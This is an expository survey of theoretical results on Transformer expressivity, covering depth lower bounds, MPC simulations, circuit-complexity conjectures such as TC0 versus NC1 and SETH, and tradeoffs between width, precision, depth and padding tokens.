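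MPC algorithms can also simulate Transformers. If Hm grows like N^δ, then O(L) rounds are enough on about N² machines with slightly more memory, N^(δ′) words each for some δ′ above δ. Each token has its own machine, and each pair of tokens has one that computes their attention score. A token's machine can't send its query to N others in one round, so a tree of additional machines relays the query and returns the results. If each machine in the tree passes the query to N^0.1 others, the tree has ten levels and each layer takes about 23 rounds.

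The two simulations do not match exactly, because one starts from about N machines and the other needs N². Liu and colleagues argue that this gap is probably unavoidable. An ordinary computer could simulate a round on N machines with small memories in little more than N steps, while attention is believed to take close to N² steps. They also propose a form of attention in which each query attends only to keys near it. Transformers with this attention can still simulate MPC algorithms, and MPC algorithms can simulate them with far fewer than N² machines.

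### Connected components

The simulation turns known parallel algorithms into Transformers. Suppose a graph has O(N) vertices and edges, and any two vertices in the same connected component are at most D steps apart. For any constant δ above 0, an MPC algorithm by Coy and Czumaj finds all the components in O(log D) rounds with N^δ words of memory per machine. To keep the embedding dimension below N^ε, one chooses δ slightly less than ε/4, so that N^(4δ) log N is eventually smaller than N^ε. The result is a Transformer with

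L = O(log D),  m = O(N^ε),  H = O(log log N)

that labels the components of every such graph.

Graph neural networks, which pass messages only along the edges of a graph, need more depth. For some graphs with N edges, such a network can't decide whether a given part of the graph is connected unless L√m is at least N^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. With m = N^0.1, that requires about N^0.2 layers. Attention avoids this limit because any two tokens can exchange information, even if no edge joins them. This advantage is in how depth grows with N, and it need not hold at every size. At N = 1,048,576, N^0.2 is 16, while log₂ N is 20.

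### Depth that grows like log N

Constant-depth Transformers stay in TC0. With order log N layers, the same conversion to circuits puts them in TC1, a larger class whose circuits have depth O(log N). *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that order log N layers are enough to solve two kinds of problem that are probably outside TC0.

The first is recognising regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a finite automaton accepts. Tracking the reshufflings of five objects is an example, with one state for each of the 120 possible orders. Each input symbol is a rule that gives the next state for every current state. Two neighbouring rules combine into one rule of the same kind, so a network can merge the rules in pairs over about log₂ N rounds, as a circuit does for the reshufflings.

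If every layer can have its own weights, the construction takes 4⌈log₂ N⌉ + 5 layers. The formula also gives the longest input the construction can handle at a fixed depth. A model with 32 layers can recognise any regular language on inputs of up to 64 tokens, and a model with 80 layers can do so up to 262,144 tokens, so adding 48 layers multiplies the maximum length by 4,096. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000 for these lengths, but those figures leave out the rounding up in their formula.)

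The second problem is deciding whether a directed graph with n vertices has a path from one given vertex to another. After t rounds, the network has a table recording, for every pair of vertices, whether a path of at most 2^t edges leads from the first to the second. In the next round, it checks every vertex k as a halfway point between each pair i and j. If the table has a path from i to k and one from k to j, joining them gives a path from i to j of at most 2^(t+1) edges. In the graph 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5, the first round finds the paths from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5, and the second joins them into a path from 1 to 5.

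Each round takes two layers, and the whole computation takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉. So 32 layers are enough for a graph with 128 vertices, and 80 are enough for about 2.1 billion, a size Merrill and Sabharwal call practically unbounded. But the construction also needs n³ padding tokens, one for each choice of i, k and j. That is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 vertices and 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so padding limits the graph size long before depth does. The MPC construction needs no padding for sparse graphs, but its embedding dimension grows like N^ε, and it doesn't count the resources the MLPs use.

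### Looped layers

A looped Transformer applies the same block of layers several times, so its depth can grow without new parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal construct one that recognises regular languages with a block of eight layers that runs ⌈log₂ N⌉ times, followed by nine more layers. The same weights work for inputs of every length. An input of 1,048,576 tokens passes through 169 layers, which share 17 sets of weights. The version without looping has 85 layers, each with its own weights.

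The block of layers is longer because the same weights have to work in every round. In the first round, each token combines its rule with its neighbour's, while in the tenth it combines groups of 512 tokens. The network has to divide position numbers by the current group size to find which tokens should act in a given round. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed stack of seven layers can divide any number up to the token's own position.

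Suppose a Transformer has to divide position 11 by 4. In the first layer, each position i attends to position i/4 if it exists. Position 8 attends to position 2, so it stores that it is a multiple of 4 with quotient 2. Position 11 has no match because there is no position 2.75. In the second layer, position 11 copies the quotient 2 from position 8, the nearest multiple of 4 to its left. Later layers count the positions after 8 with the same quotient. These are 9, 10 and 11, so the remainder is 3.

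The residual connection causes another difficulty, because a second pass through the block would add new results to the old ones. The block therefore has to erase its intermediate values before it runs again.

With enough padding, looped depth corresponds exactly to circuit depth. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* studies Transformers with polynomially many padding tokens and a block that runs on the order of (log N)^d times, for any whole number d ≥ 1. If precision grows like log N, these Transformers compute exactly what threshold circuits of depth O((log N)^d) can. If precision is constant, they compute exactly what circuits of that depth without majority gates can. In either case, making the model wider doesn't let it compute anything more, and neither does raising precision beyond O(log N).

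Even this much depth is probably not enough to evaluate an arbitrary Boolean circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that no fixed power of log N layers would be enough if, as most researchers believe, some problems solvable in polynomial time can't be solved quickly in parallel.

### A hierarchy with one layer per level

The belief that constant depth is too little for regular languages depends on the unproved conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different. But Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, without relying on any conjecture, that every additional layer makes new tasks possible for one kind of Transformer. Their models use future masking, have no position vectors, and apply the same weights to every input length. All numbers have fixed precision except the sums inside attention.

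These Transformers are equivalent to programs in C-RASP, the language of counts and comparisons. The number of layers equals how deeply the program nests its counts. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) notes that a program with q subformulas needs a model width of at most about 2q.

The separating task is to recognise strings with exactly k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a. For k = 2, the string aabb qualifies but abab doesn't. One layer without position vectors can't distinguish them, because the last token in both strings has the same query and averages over the same keys and values. With two layers, the first can compute at each token whether a b came before it, and the second can compute at the last token whether any a had a b before it. In general, k layers are enough for k blocks, and k − 1 layers fail however wide they are.

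The proof removes one level of nesting at a time. It treats a string as a path on a grid that goes one step right for each a and one step up for each b. An innermost comparison, such as "there are more a's than b's so far", corresponds to a straight line across the grid. The program has only finitely many such lines, so a large enough grid contains a large rectangle that none of them crosses. The proof then fixes the beginning and end of the string so that the rest of the path stays inside this rectangle. Every innermost comparison has a constant value there, so replacing each one with its constant gives a program with one fewer level of nesting.

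Repeating this eventually leaves a program of depth 1, which can only count the a's and b's in the part of the string that is still free. But the number of blocks also depends on the order of those symbols, so the program gives the same answer for two strings with different numbers of blocks and is wrong about one of them.

The task is hard only because the model has no information about positions. If each token had access to the previous symbol, two layers would be enough for any number of blocks. The first would mark every change of symbol, and the second would count the marks. Yang and colleagues prove the same hierarchy for models with common kinds of position encoding, using a different set of languages. However, they expect a model with too few layers to fail only on extremely long inputs. The theorem also doesn't cover models whose weights or precision grow with N. Chen, Peng and Wu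 prove an unconditional bound that does cover such models, using a task that requires composing several functions.

### Looking ahead in a graph search

A two-layer Transformer can carry out depth-first search, but it chooses among unvisited neighbours without checking which of them leads to the target. In November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi showed that a Transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can check whether the target is within 2^(k−3) edges of each neighbour and move to one that passes the test. That distance is one edge with three layers and 128 edges with ten.

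This is again a doubling construction, but each token must store a set of vertices instead of a single pointer. The second layer records which vertices are one step away from each end of an edge. In each of the next k − 3 layers, a token uses its current set as a query, collects the sets of all the vertices in it, and adds them together, which doubles the distance covered. Storing a set takes one coordinate per vertex, so the representation size is of order V log V for V vertices, the same as for two layers.

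Ma and Sojoudi checked their proofs in the Lean proof system, but they give only a construction and don't prove that fewer layers could not look equally far ahead. The construction also uses attention without future masking, unlike models that generate text. A better choice of neighbour does not guarantee a short search, because the model computes only whether the target is within range, not which neighbour is closest to the target. When the target is too far away, the model goes back to an ordinary search.

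### A task where doubling is unnecessary

A doubling construction can use more layers than necessary even when it looks like the best possible method. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, studied a task in which the model predicts the next symbol from the last k. The model has to find every earlier occurrence of those k symbols in the input and work out how often each symbol came next.

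Without MLPs and layer normalisation, two layers can do this if the first has k heads, one for each of the previous k positions. With one head per layer, about log₂ k layers are enough. The first layer combines each symbol with the one before it, the second combines these pairs into groups of four, and so on. Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that such models need about log₂ k layers, under an assumption about their attention patterns.

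With MLPs and layer normalisation, however, three layers with one head each are enough for every k. For k = 1,000, that means three layers instead of about ten. Layer normalisation seems essential to this reduction, so the logarithmic lower bound depends on what the simplified model leaves out as well as on the task.

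## Which lower bounds depend on unproved conjectures?

Theorists have proved some limits on Transformers outright. Other limits depend on conjectures about circuits, parallel algorithms or running times, and in October 2026 one of these conjectures turned out to be false.

| Limit | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One layer needs Hmp of order N for induction heads | None | Proved |
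| Constant depth and constant precision cannot compute parity, if the network rounds after every addition | None | Proved |
| A decoder with L layers needs Hmp above a small power of N to compose L functions | None | Proved |
| Constant depth cannot track reshufflings of five objects | TC0 differs from NC1 | Appears open |
| Following k hops takes order log k layers | One-versus-two-cycle conjecture | Appears open |
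| Match3 is hard for small Transformers of any fixed depth | Itself a conjecture | Appears open |
| Computing attention takes close to N² steps | SETH, or the orthogonal vectors conjecture | SETH is false, the other appears open |

### Composing functions with one layer too few

The INDEX argument works only for a single layer. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional lower bound on the size of softmax Transformers with several layers. It applies to decoders, which use future masking, but not to encoders such as BERT, in which every token can attend to every other.

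Their task is to compose L functions. For L = 2, the prompt lists all the entries of a function z₂, then those of a smaller function z₁, then a number z₀, and finally a query w. The answer is z₂(w, z₁(z₀)). If z₀ = 2, w = 2, z₁(2) = 1 and z₂(2, 1) = 4, the model has to find the 1 before it can look up the 4. For larger L, the prompt lists more functions, again in reverse order of use, and w has a separate part for each function from z₂ on.

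Three layers with one head each are enough for L = 2. The last token reads z₀ in the first layer, looks up z₁(z₀) in the second and finds the answer in the third. In general, L + 1 layers can do the task with an embedding dimension that grows like a power of log N. Chen and colleagues proved that L layers cannot do it if

Hmp ≤ N^(2^(−4L))

This holds for any MLPs and for L up to roughly log log N. Removing one layer therefore raises the required size from a power of log N to a power of N.

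The doubling method that shortens other chains of look-ups doesn't help here, because a token in the z₁ table can attend to the earlier z₂ table but not to w, which comes later. The token would have to carry the entries of z₂ for every possible w, and Chen and colleagues choose the table sizes so that these don't fit. An encoder can copy w to every token in its first layer and then use doubling, which takes at most 2 log₂ L + 1 layers. For L = 16, the encoder needs at most 9 layers, whereas a small decoder needs 17.

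The exponent in the bound is tiny. For L = 2 it is 1/256, so at N = 1,048,576 the bound only requires Hmp to exceed 1.06. It would rule out a two-layer decoder with a representation size of 1,024 only for prompts of at least 2^2560 tokens. The theorem establishes how size must grow as prompt length increases without limit, but it gives no useful limit on model size at realistic prompt lengths.

### Players who forget

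To prove the bound, Chen and colleagues replace the decoder with a game, which they call the autoregressive communication model. Each table has its own player, as do z₀ and w, and the players stand in the order of the prompt. The game has one round for each of the L layers. In every round, each player tells the players before it everything it knows. They reply with at most 2Hmp bits for each token the asking player holds, which is enough for the partial sums of an attention layer. The asking player keeps the replies, but the players who answered forget what they heard.

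This forgetting corresponds to future masking. The player for z₂ can use w to choose a reply but cannot store w for the next round. After L rounds, the player who holds w must give the answer.

The proof works by finding inputs that the later players cannot tell apart. After each round, it keeps a large set of possible early tables that all produced the same messages, whichever of the remaining later inputs the other players hold. This set shrinks each round, and the proof must show that it never becomes too small.

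In the example, z₂ has four entries with four possible values each, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible functions. Suppose the last player has received the same messages for all the functions that remain in the set. For each value of w, it then gives the same answer for all of them. With z₁(z₀) = 1 and w equal to 1 or 2, its answers can be correct for all of them only if the functions agree on z₂(1, 1) and z₂(2, 1). Only 4² = 16 functions have any given pair of values there, so if more than 16 remain, the last player is wrong about at least one of them.

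While the later players still cannot distinguish the possible versions of a middle table, they send the same messages in the next round for every version. The proof can therefore fix the replies to those players once, instead of separately for each version. This loses far fewer of the early tables and keeps the set from shrinking too fast.

### Why encoders are harder

In an encoder, the early players would remember what they heard, so the proof would fail. A more general obstacle is that encoders can simulate circuits made of symmetric gates, as Chen and colleagues show. The output of a symmetric gate, such as majority or parity, depends only on how many of its inputs are 1. If a circuit has N inputs, s wires and depth L, an encoder with 6L layers and a representation size of about (s/N)² can simulate it.

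A token simulates a gate by using a separate head to fetch the value on each incoming wire. If the gate has more wires than the layer has heads, several tokens each count some of the wires, and another head combines their counts. For a circuit with ten wires per input, the construction uses 50 heads with 50 coordinates each, regardless of input length.

A lower bound for encoders would also be a lower bound for circuits. If every 18-layer encoder needed Hmp of order N^ε for some task, then every symmetric circuit of depth 3 would need at least about N^(1+ε/2) wires to solve it. When Chen and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that any explicit task needs more than a linear number of wires at depth 3. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a standard technique, random restriction, does not work on symmetric functions. It fixes most inputs at random, which turns many AND and OR gates into constants,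 but a parity gate still computes the parity of the remaining inputs.

A result from November 2026 slightly improved the known bounds. An OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication contains a bound for element distinctness, the task of checking that no entry in a list occurs twice. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) uses that bound to prove in Lean that circuits of two-input gates need at least order n(log n)^η gates for a list of n bits, where η is some unspecified positive constant. O(w) two-input gates can replace a symmetric gate with w wires, so the bound also applies to the number of wires in symmetric circuits of any depth, and a linear number of wires is too few. But n(log n)^η is still far below N^(1+ε/2), and proving an encoder bound of order N^ε would still be a major advance in circuit theory.

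The barrier concerns encoders whose weights may differ between positions. If all positions share the same few weights, a small encoder has a short description, and a classical theorem about running time already shows that it cannot do some tasks. Chen and colleagues consider such a bound uninteresting because it shows only that the weights cannot store much.

A similar obstacle applies to proving lower bounds for feed-forward networks. Chen and colleagues cite work by Vardi and others on functions that are easy to compute and not extremely steep. Proving a tradeoff between depth and width for these functions in networks of four or more layers would run into barriers from circuit complexity. The known separations avoid these barriers either by comparing only two and three layers, as Eldan and Shamir do, or by using very steep functions such as Telgarsky's sawtooth.

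### TC0 and NC1

AI systems settled many problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently none of the three conjectures that matter most for the depth and size of Transformers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by 7 October, and none of the three conjectures appears in the group headings. The best-known later results, on satisfiability, algebraic circuits and matrix multiplication, do not settle them either.

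The first conjecture, that TC0 is smaller than NC1, supports the claim that constant-depth Transformers cannot track a long sequence of reshufflings. These Transformers have been proved to compute only functions in TC0. If TC0 and NC1 were equal, the claim would be false for Transformers of polynomial width, because Li and colleagues showed that such Transformers can compute everything in TC0 with O(log N) bits. It would still be unknown whether much smaller Transformers could track the sequence.

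Known bounds are far from separating the two classes. According to Chen and colleagues, the best bound for threshold circuits of depth d is N^(1+c^(−d)) wires, where c is a constant above 1, so the exponent approaches 1 as d grows. Eric Allender and Michal Koucký showed in 2010 that for some problems in NC1, a bound of N^(1+ε) with the same ε at every depth would be enough to separate the classes. Reshuffling is one of these problems, because a circuit can process a long sequence in short blocks and then combine the results in the same way. If reshuffling had constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size, this method would give circuits of nearly linear size.

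In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result concerns circuits that build polynomials by adding and multiplying. Anthropic showed that the permanent, a polynomial in the entries of an n × n matrix, needs circuits of size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), which grows faster than any power of n. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not imply the corresponding statement about Boolean circuits, which may be much more powerful. It also does not provide a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

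### One cycle or two

Suppose an algorithm receives, in arbitrary order, the edges of a graph that is either one cycle of N vertices or two separate cycles of N/2 vertices each. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is that, for every constant δ below 1, an MPC algorithm needs Ω(log N) rounds to distinguish the two cases if each machine has O(N^δ) words of memory, even if the number of machines grows polynomially in N.

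Every vertex has exactly two neighbours in both cases, so the graphs look the same from close up. Doubling the length of the known paths in every round solves the problem in about log₂ N rounds, and the conjecture is that no method is faster by more than a constant factor. MPC algorithms can simulate an efficient Transformer with L layers in O(L) rounds, so if the conjecture holds, the Transformer also needs order log N layers. Sanford and colleagues derive the log k bound for k hops in the same way.

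A proof of the conjecture would also separate NC1 from the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory. MPC algorithms can evaluate an NC1 circuit in a constant number of rounds by cutting it into a constant number of slices of δ log₂ N levels each. Each gate has two inputs, so a gate at the top of a slice depends on at most N^δ values from the slice below, which fit into one machine. If the conjecture is true, the cycle problem is therefore not in NC1. But an ordinary computer can solve it with O(log N) bits of memory by walking around a cycle and counting the steps.

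### Match3 with several layers

Sanford and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that Match3 remains hard for Transformers with more than one layer. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) states the conjecture as a lower bound: the product mHL must be at least some fixed power of N. If this is true, even log N layers would not be enough for a model with few heads and a small embedding dimension.

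Circuit classes cannot help to prove this conjecture, because Match3 is in AC0: if the numbers have O(log N) bits, a constant-depth circuit with polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates can test all the triples at once. Composing a fixed number of functions is also in AC0. The conjecture therefore concerns the gap between small Transformers and those of polynomial width, about which the TC0 limit gives no information. For encoders whose weights may vary with position, a proof would also have to overcome the barrier of symmetric circuits.

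Match3 closely resembles 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Computer scientists long believed that 3SUM takes about n² steps for n numbers, but *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) gave an algorithm that takes O(n^1.9992) steps. The faster algorithm doesn't affect the conjecture about Transformers, which is that a small Transformer cannot bring the right numbers together. Even a small Transformer computes about N² attention scores, so it already had enough time for the textbook algorithm.

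### What SETH said

A k-SAT formula is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition specifies values for at most k variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. The k-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of values meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT with n variables requires at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. The strong version, SETH, is the conjecture that for every ε > 0, there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, so the advantage over trying every assignment disappears as k grows.

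OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT for every fixed k in

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The fraction log log n / √(log n) tends to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c, which refutes both hypotheses. It falls very slowly, however. With base-2 logarithms the fraction is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.66 for 2^100 variables.

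SETH mattered for attention because it implies that finding orthogonal vectors is slow. The task is to find, among N vectors of zeros and ones, two that never have a 1 in the same coordinate. Under the orthogonal vectors conjecture, no algorithm can do this in N^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0 if the vectors have more than order log N coordinates.

To see the connection, take the conditions "x or y" and "not x or not y". Give each value of each variable a vector with one coordinate per condition, containing 0 if the value meets that condition by itself and 1 if it does not:

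| Value | Vector |
| --- | --- |
| x false | (1, 0) |
| x true | (0, 1) |
| y false | (1, 0) |
| y true | (0, 1) |

The vectors for "x false" and "y true" are orthogonal, so this assignment meets both conditions. With n variables, one splits them into two halves and writes a vector for each of the 2^(n/2) assignments to each half. An algorithm that found orthogonal pairs among N vectors in N^(2−ε) steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps, contradicting SETH.

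### Which attention results assumed it

Alman and Song used SETH to show that attention takes close to N² steps once its entries are large enough, and Haverbeck and colleagues used it for much rougher approximations. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) used it to argue that faster architectures can't do some tasks that a Transformer can. Their task is to find the two most similar or least similar documents in a collection, where each document is represented by a vector that records which key words it contains. Under SETH, no method can do this for N documents in N^(2−ε) steps, so no subquadratic model could do it, including state space models such as Mamba. A Transformer with one attention head, and MLPs before and after it, can decide whether the collection contains a pair that is more, or less, similar than a given threshold.

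The attention head construction is still valid, but the claim about faster models has lost its original support. For finding the least similar pair of documents, the orthogonal vectors conjecture can replace SETH, because two documents share no key words exactly when their vectors are orthogonal.

In March 2026, Saha and colleagues showed that if either SETH or the 3-OV hypothesis holds, computing all the heads of a Transformer together saves little time over computing them one by one when m is of order log N. Computing them together still takes LHN^(2−o(1)) steps. The 3-OV hypothesis says that finding three vectors with no coordinate in which all three have a 1 takes close to N³ steps.

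In the proof, each head's weights contain one vector c, and each token supplies a vector a for its query and a vector b for its key. The score is minus the number of coordinates in which a, b and c all have a 1. An extra token always scores 0 and has the value 2, while every other token has the value 1. With hard attention, the head returns 2 if no b completes an orthogonal triple, and at most 3/2 if any does. Evaluating the LH heads therefore checks LHN² triples.

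All these theorems have the form "if SETH is true, this computation is slow". The proofs remain correct, but since SETH is false, they no longer give any reason to think the computation is slow. They don't give a fast algorithm either.

### Does the orthogonal vectors conjecture survive?

The refutation of SETH does not refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast algorithm for k-SAT, but the reduction doesn't work in the other direction. Computational Complexity notes that, in general, the consequences of ETH and SETH can be true even though both hypotheses are false. Williams's list of refuted hypotheses does not include orthogonal vectors, and no other refutation seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Alman and Song's result can therefore still rest on the orthogonal vectors conjecture.

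The reasons for believing that conjecture have weakened, though. SETH was one of the main ones, and much of what remains is that people have looked for a faster algorithm and not found one. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published a two-year-old note that gave the same kind of reason for believing that 3SUM takes quadratic time. The 3-OV hypothesis is riskier still, because a faster algorithm for pairs would refute it too. One could fix the third vector, search for a matching pair and repeat this for every choice of third vector.

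Most bounds on size and depth do not assume that satisfiability takes exponential time. The bounds for one layer and for decoders instead count the bits that players exchange, the TC0 limit counts gates and levels, and the cycle conjecture counts rounds of communication.

A lower bound on running time can also imply a lower bound on a Transformer's size when the task takes much longer than N² steps. Leaving aside its MLPs, a Transformer needs about LHmN² steps. The 3-OV hypothesis implies that finding an orthogonal triple among N vectors takes N^(3−o(1)) steps. The size bound depends on this hypothesis: if it holds, any Transformer that finds such a triple using easily computed weights and MLPs that take little computation must have LHm of at least N^(1−o(1)).

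One result on running time became stronger that autumn. Saha and colleagues also considered m of order N, where most of the computation is multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes about N^ω operations, and in March nobody knew whether ω was greater than 2. They proved that if it is, arithmetic circuits for a whole Transformer need size LHN^(ω−o(1)), even if the circuits can also compute exponentials and logarithms. OpenAI has since proved that ω is exactly 9/4, as Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts. The bound is now LHN^(2.25−o(1)) and needs no conjecture, though it concerns heads large enough to hold the whole input.

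## When can one resource replace another?

The one-layer lower bounds apply only to the product Hmp, so a network can meet them with more heads or more precision. Most exchanges are less even. More bits per number can make up for a narrow model, but not the reverse. On some graph tasks, a slight increase in width seems to cut the necessary depth from order log n to two layers.

### Telling positions apart

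Giving each of N positions its own vector takes about log₂ N bits per vector, so the volume, precision times model width, must be at least that large. For N = 1,048,576, that is 20 bits, which could be 20 one-bit coordinates or one 20-bit coordinate. With less volume, some positions share a vector, and no attention head can use that vector to single out one of them.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* determines exactly what Transformers of constant depth can compute once their volume is at least of order log N. They need polynomially many padding tokens, and a machine with O(log N) memory must be able to construct them.

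| Precision | Width | What they compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | From order log N up to any power of N | AC0 |
| Order log N | From constant up to any power of N | TC0 |
| Any power of N | From constant up to any power of N | TC0 |

To simulate a circuit, the Transformer uses one padding token for each gate and one for each wire. It computes each level of the circuit in two attention layers. In the first, every wire token fetches the value at its source. In the second, every gate token collects the values from its wire tokens and computes its output. The padding matters because a circuit can have N⁵ gates, whereas N tokens compute only N² attention scores per head.

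Wire tokens need the addresses of other tokens. An earlier construction by London and Kanade writes these in binary, which takes order log N coordinates of constant precision. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* replaces the address n with two coordinates:

(√(1/n), √(1 − 1/n))

Each such vector has length 1, so its inner product with another such vector is largest when the two are equal. The position vector shrinks to seven coordinates, four for two addresses and three for flags. For 1,048,576 positions, the binary version needs 163 coordinates.

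The numbers in those seven coordinates must be very precise. The vectors for positions 10 and 11 have an inner product of 0.99988, where a perfect match gives 1, and the gap between neighbours shrinks roughly as 1/(8n³) at position n. For N positions, the construction therefore multiplies the queries by N⁵ and uses at least 6 log₂ N bits on each side of the binary point. With 1,048,576 positions, that means a factor of about 10³⁰ and at least 240 bits per number.

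### Why width cannot replace precision

A constant-precision model of width N can store the whole input at every token, but it can't count the 1s in it. Rounding soon stops its running totals from growing, and extra width only adds more totals that stop as early. The MLP doesn't help, because every hidden unit also adds up its inputs with rounding.

A gate token can still detect whether any of its wires carries a 1, because a single 1 is enough to make the average ⅛ in the eight-bit fixed-point format. This is enough to compute OR gates and, with NOT, AND gates, but computing a majority gate would require counting the 1s.

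Extra depth solves the problem because the model can add the bits in small groups, write each total in binary across several coordinates, and combine the totals over order log N layers. With that much looped depth and enough padding, constant-precision models can compute everything in TC0.

The limit on width disappears under the communication-style convention, because the MLP could then compute any function of the stored input.

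The result also compares only broad classes. It shows that extra width does not let a model solve new tasks when the model may use any polynomial number of padding tokens, but a wider model might need far fewer of them. Replacing average-hard attention with softmax also requires multiplying the attention scores by a factor that can grow like a power of N. Finally, the proofs use fixed-point arithmetic, so the upper limits may not carry over to floating point.

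Only the activations, the numbers computed from the input, need order log N bits. The weights can have fewer, which is encouraging for engineers who quantise their models.

### Graph tasks at constant depth

Width can replace depth on many graph tasks. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) gives the Transformer one token for each of a graph's n vertices. Token i starts with row i of the adjacency matrix, a list of n bits that records which vertices vertex i has edges to. The Transformer has constant depth, O(log n) bits of precision and arbitrary MLPs.

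| Task | Width that is enough | Width that is too small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find each vertex's degree | O(log n) | |
| Distinguish one cycle from two | O(n) | n^(1−ε), if the cycle conjecture holds |
| Find two vertices with edges in both directions | O(n) | Below order n/(HpL) |
| Decide whether a graph is connected | n times a power of log n | n^(1−ε), if the cycle conjecture holds |
| Count copies of a pattern with k vertices | O(n^(2−1/k)) | |
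| Verify an Eulerian cycle | O(n²) | n^(2−ε), if the cycle conjecture holds |

Two layers suffice for the cycle problem. Every vertex has two neighbours, j and k, and an MLP reduces its row to j + k and j² + k². These two numbers determine the neighbours. For example, 10 and 58 can only come from 3 and 7. Each token writes its own number and those of its neighbours into three reserved slots of a vector with 3n coordinates. A head then averages all the vectors, which gives every token the whole graph. This is the degenerate construction that packs the input into one vector, and it works at linear width only because the graph has just n edges.

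A dense graph has about n² possible edges, too many to store in a vector of n numbers with O(log n) bits each. To decide whether such a graph is connected, Yehudai and colleagues use a method by Ahn, Guha and McGregor that randomly compresses each row of the adjacency matrix into a list of numbers whose length is a power of log n. The compressed rows fit into one token and are enough to determine, with high probability, whether the graph is connected.

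Finding two vertices with edges in both directions between them uses attention more directly. The token for vertex i attends equally to the vertices that i has edges to, averages their rows of the adjacency matrix, and multiplies the result by the number of edges leaving i. Entry j of the new row is then the number of two-step routes from i to j. If entry i is not zero, i has an edge to another vertex that also has an edge back to i.

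The matching lower bound needs no conjecture. Take 2n vertices in two halves. Alice knows the edges from the first half to the second, and Bob knows the edges back. Some pair has edges in both directions exactly when their two lists of n² bits both have a 1 in the same place, so this is set disjointness and takes at least n² bits of communication. Simulating one layer takes order nHmp bits, which gives

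LHmp = Ω(n)

Depth appears in this bound because the residual connection keeps each token's original row available to later layers, so many layers with small heads can pass the information along gradually. But the token's vector still has to hold that row. If the model width is too small for it, Bob can send Alice all his tokens' vectors after the first layer, and she can compute the remaining layers alone. Extra depth can therefore make up for small heads here, but not for a small volume.

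The bound also depends on how the graph is encoded. If every edge had its own token, attention could match the token for u → v with the token for v → u using about 2 log₂ n coordinates, much as in Match2. Dense graphs would then need about n² tokens instead of n, and each head would compute about n⁴ scores instead of n². If each vertex has at most d edges, a single layer of width O(d log n) is also enough with the original encoding.

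Counting patterns takes more than linear width. To count triangles in a graph with 1,000 vertices, the construction divides the vertices into ten groups of 100. Each token collects the edges within one set of three groups, and its MLP counts the triangles there. There are enough tokens to cover every such set. Ignoring constants, the width is 1,000^(5/3), or 100,000, compared with a million for storing the whole graph. As the pattern gets larger, the saving shrinks and the MLP's running time grows exponentially.

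The last task in the table, checking an Eulerian cycle, seems to need almost n² coordinates. An Eulerian cycle uses every edge exactly once. The input lists pairs of consecutive edges, and the model must decide whether they form one such cycle. The proof starts from the problem of telling one cycle from two on n² vertices, then merges those vertices at random into n vertices, keeping all the edges. The listed pairs still record how the original edges were joined, so a model that solves the Eulerian task can also tell whether the original graph had one cycle or two.

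### Blank tokens instead of width

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, studied the exchange between width and blank tokens at depth O(log N), where N is the graph's number of vertices plus edges. For tasks such as checking whether a graph contains a cycle, a width slightly above √N is enough without any blank tokens. A width of N^ε is also enough, for any ε above 0, but their construction then uses up to almost N⁴ blank tokens. For N = 1,000 and ignoring constants, the first option needs a width of a little over 32, while the second uses up to a trillion blank tokens.

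Both constructions simulate MPC algorithms, with tokens in place of machines. When each machine has little memory, the known methods first turn the task into a larger connectivity problem, which requires extra machines and therefore extra tokens. If each machine has more than √N words of memory, another algorithm needs no more machines than there are input tokens.

For shortest paths and similar tasks, Sanford and colleagues could prove only that a wide model is sufficient. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* has since shown that padding can replace the width here too. A padded, looped model with constant precision, width of order log N and order log N rounds can solve every problem in NL, the class that contains the yes-or-no versions of these tasks.

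Blank tokens probably can't replace depth in the same way. If the cycle conjecture is true, a model with Hm = O(N^ε), for some ε below 1, needs order log N layers to check for cycles, even with polynomially many blank tokens.

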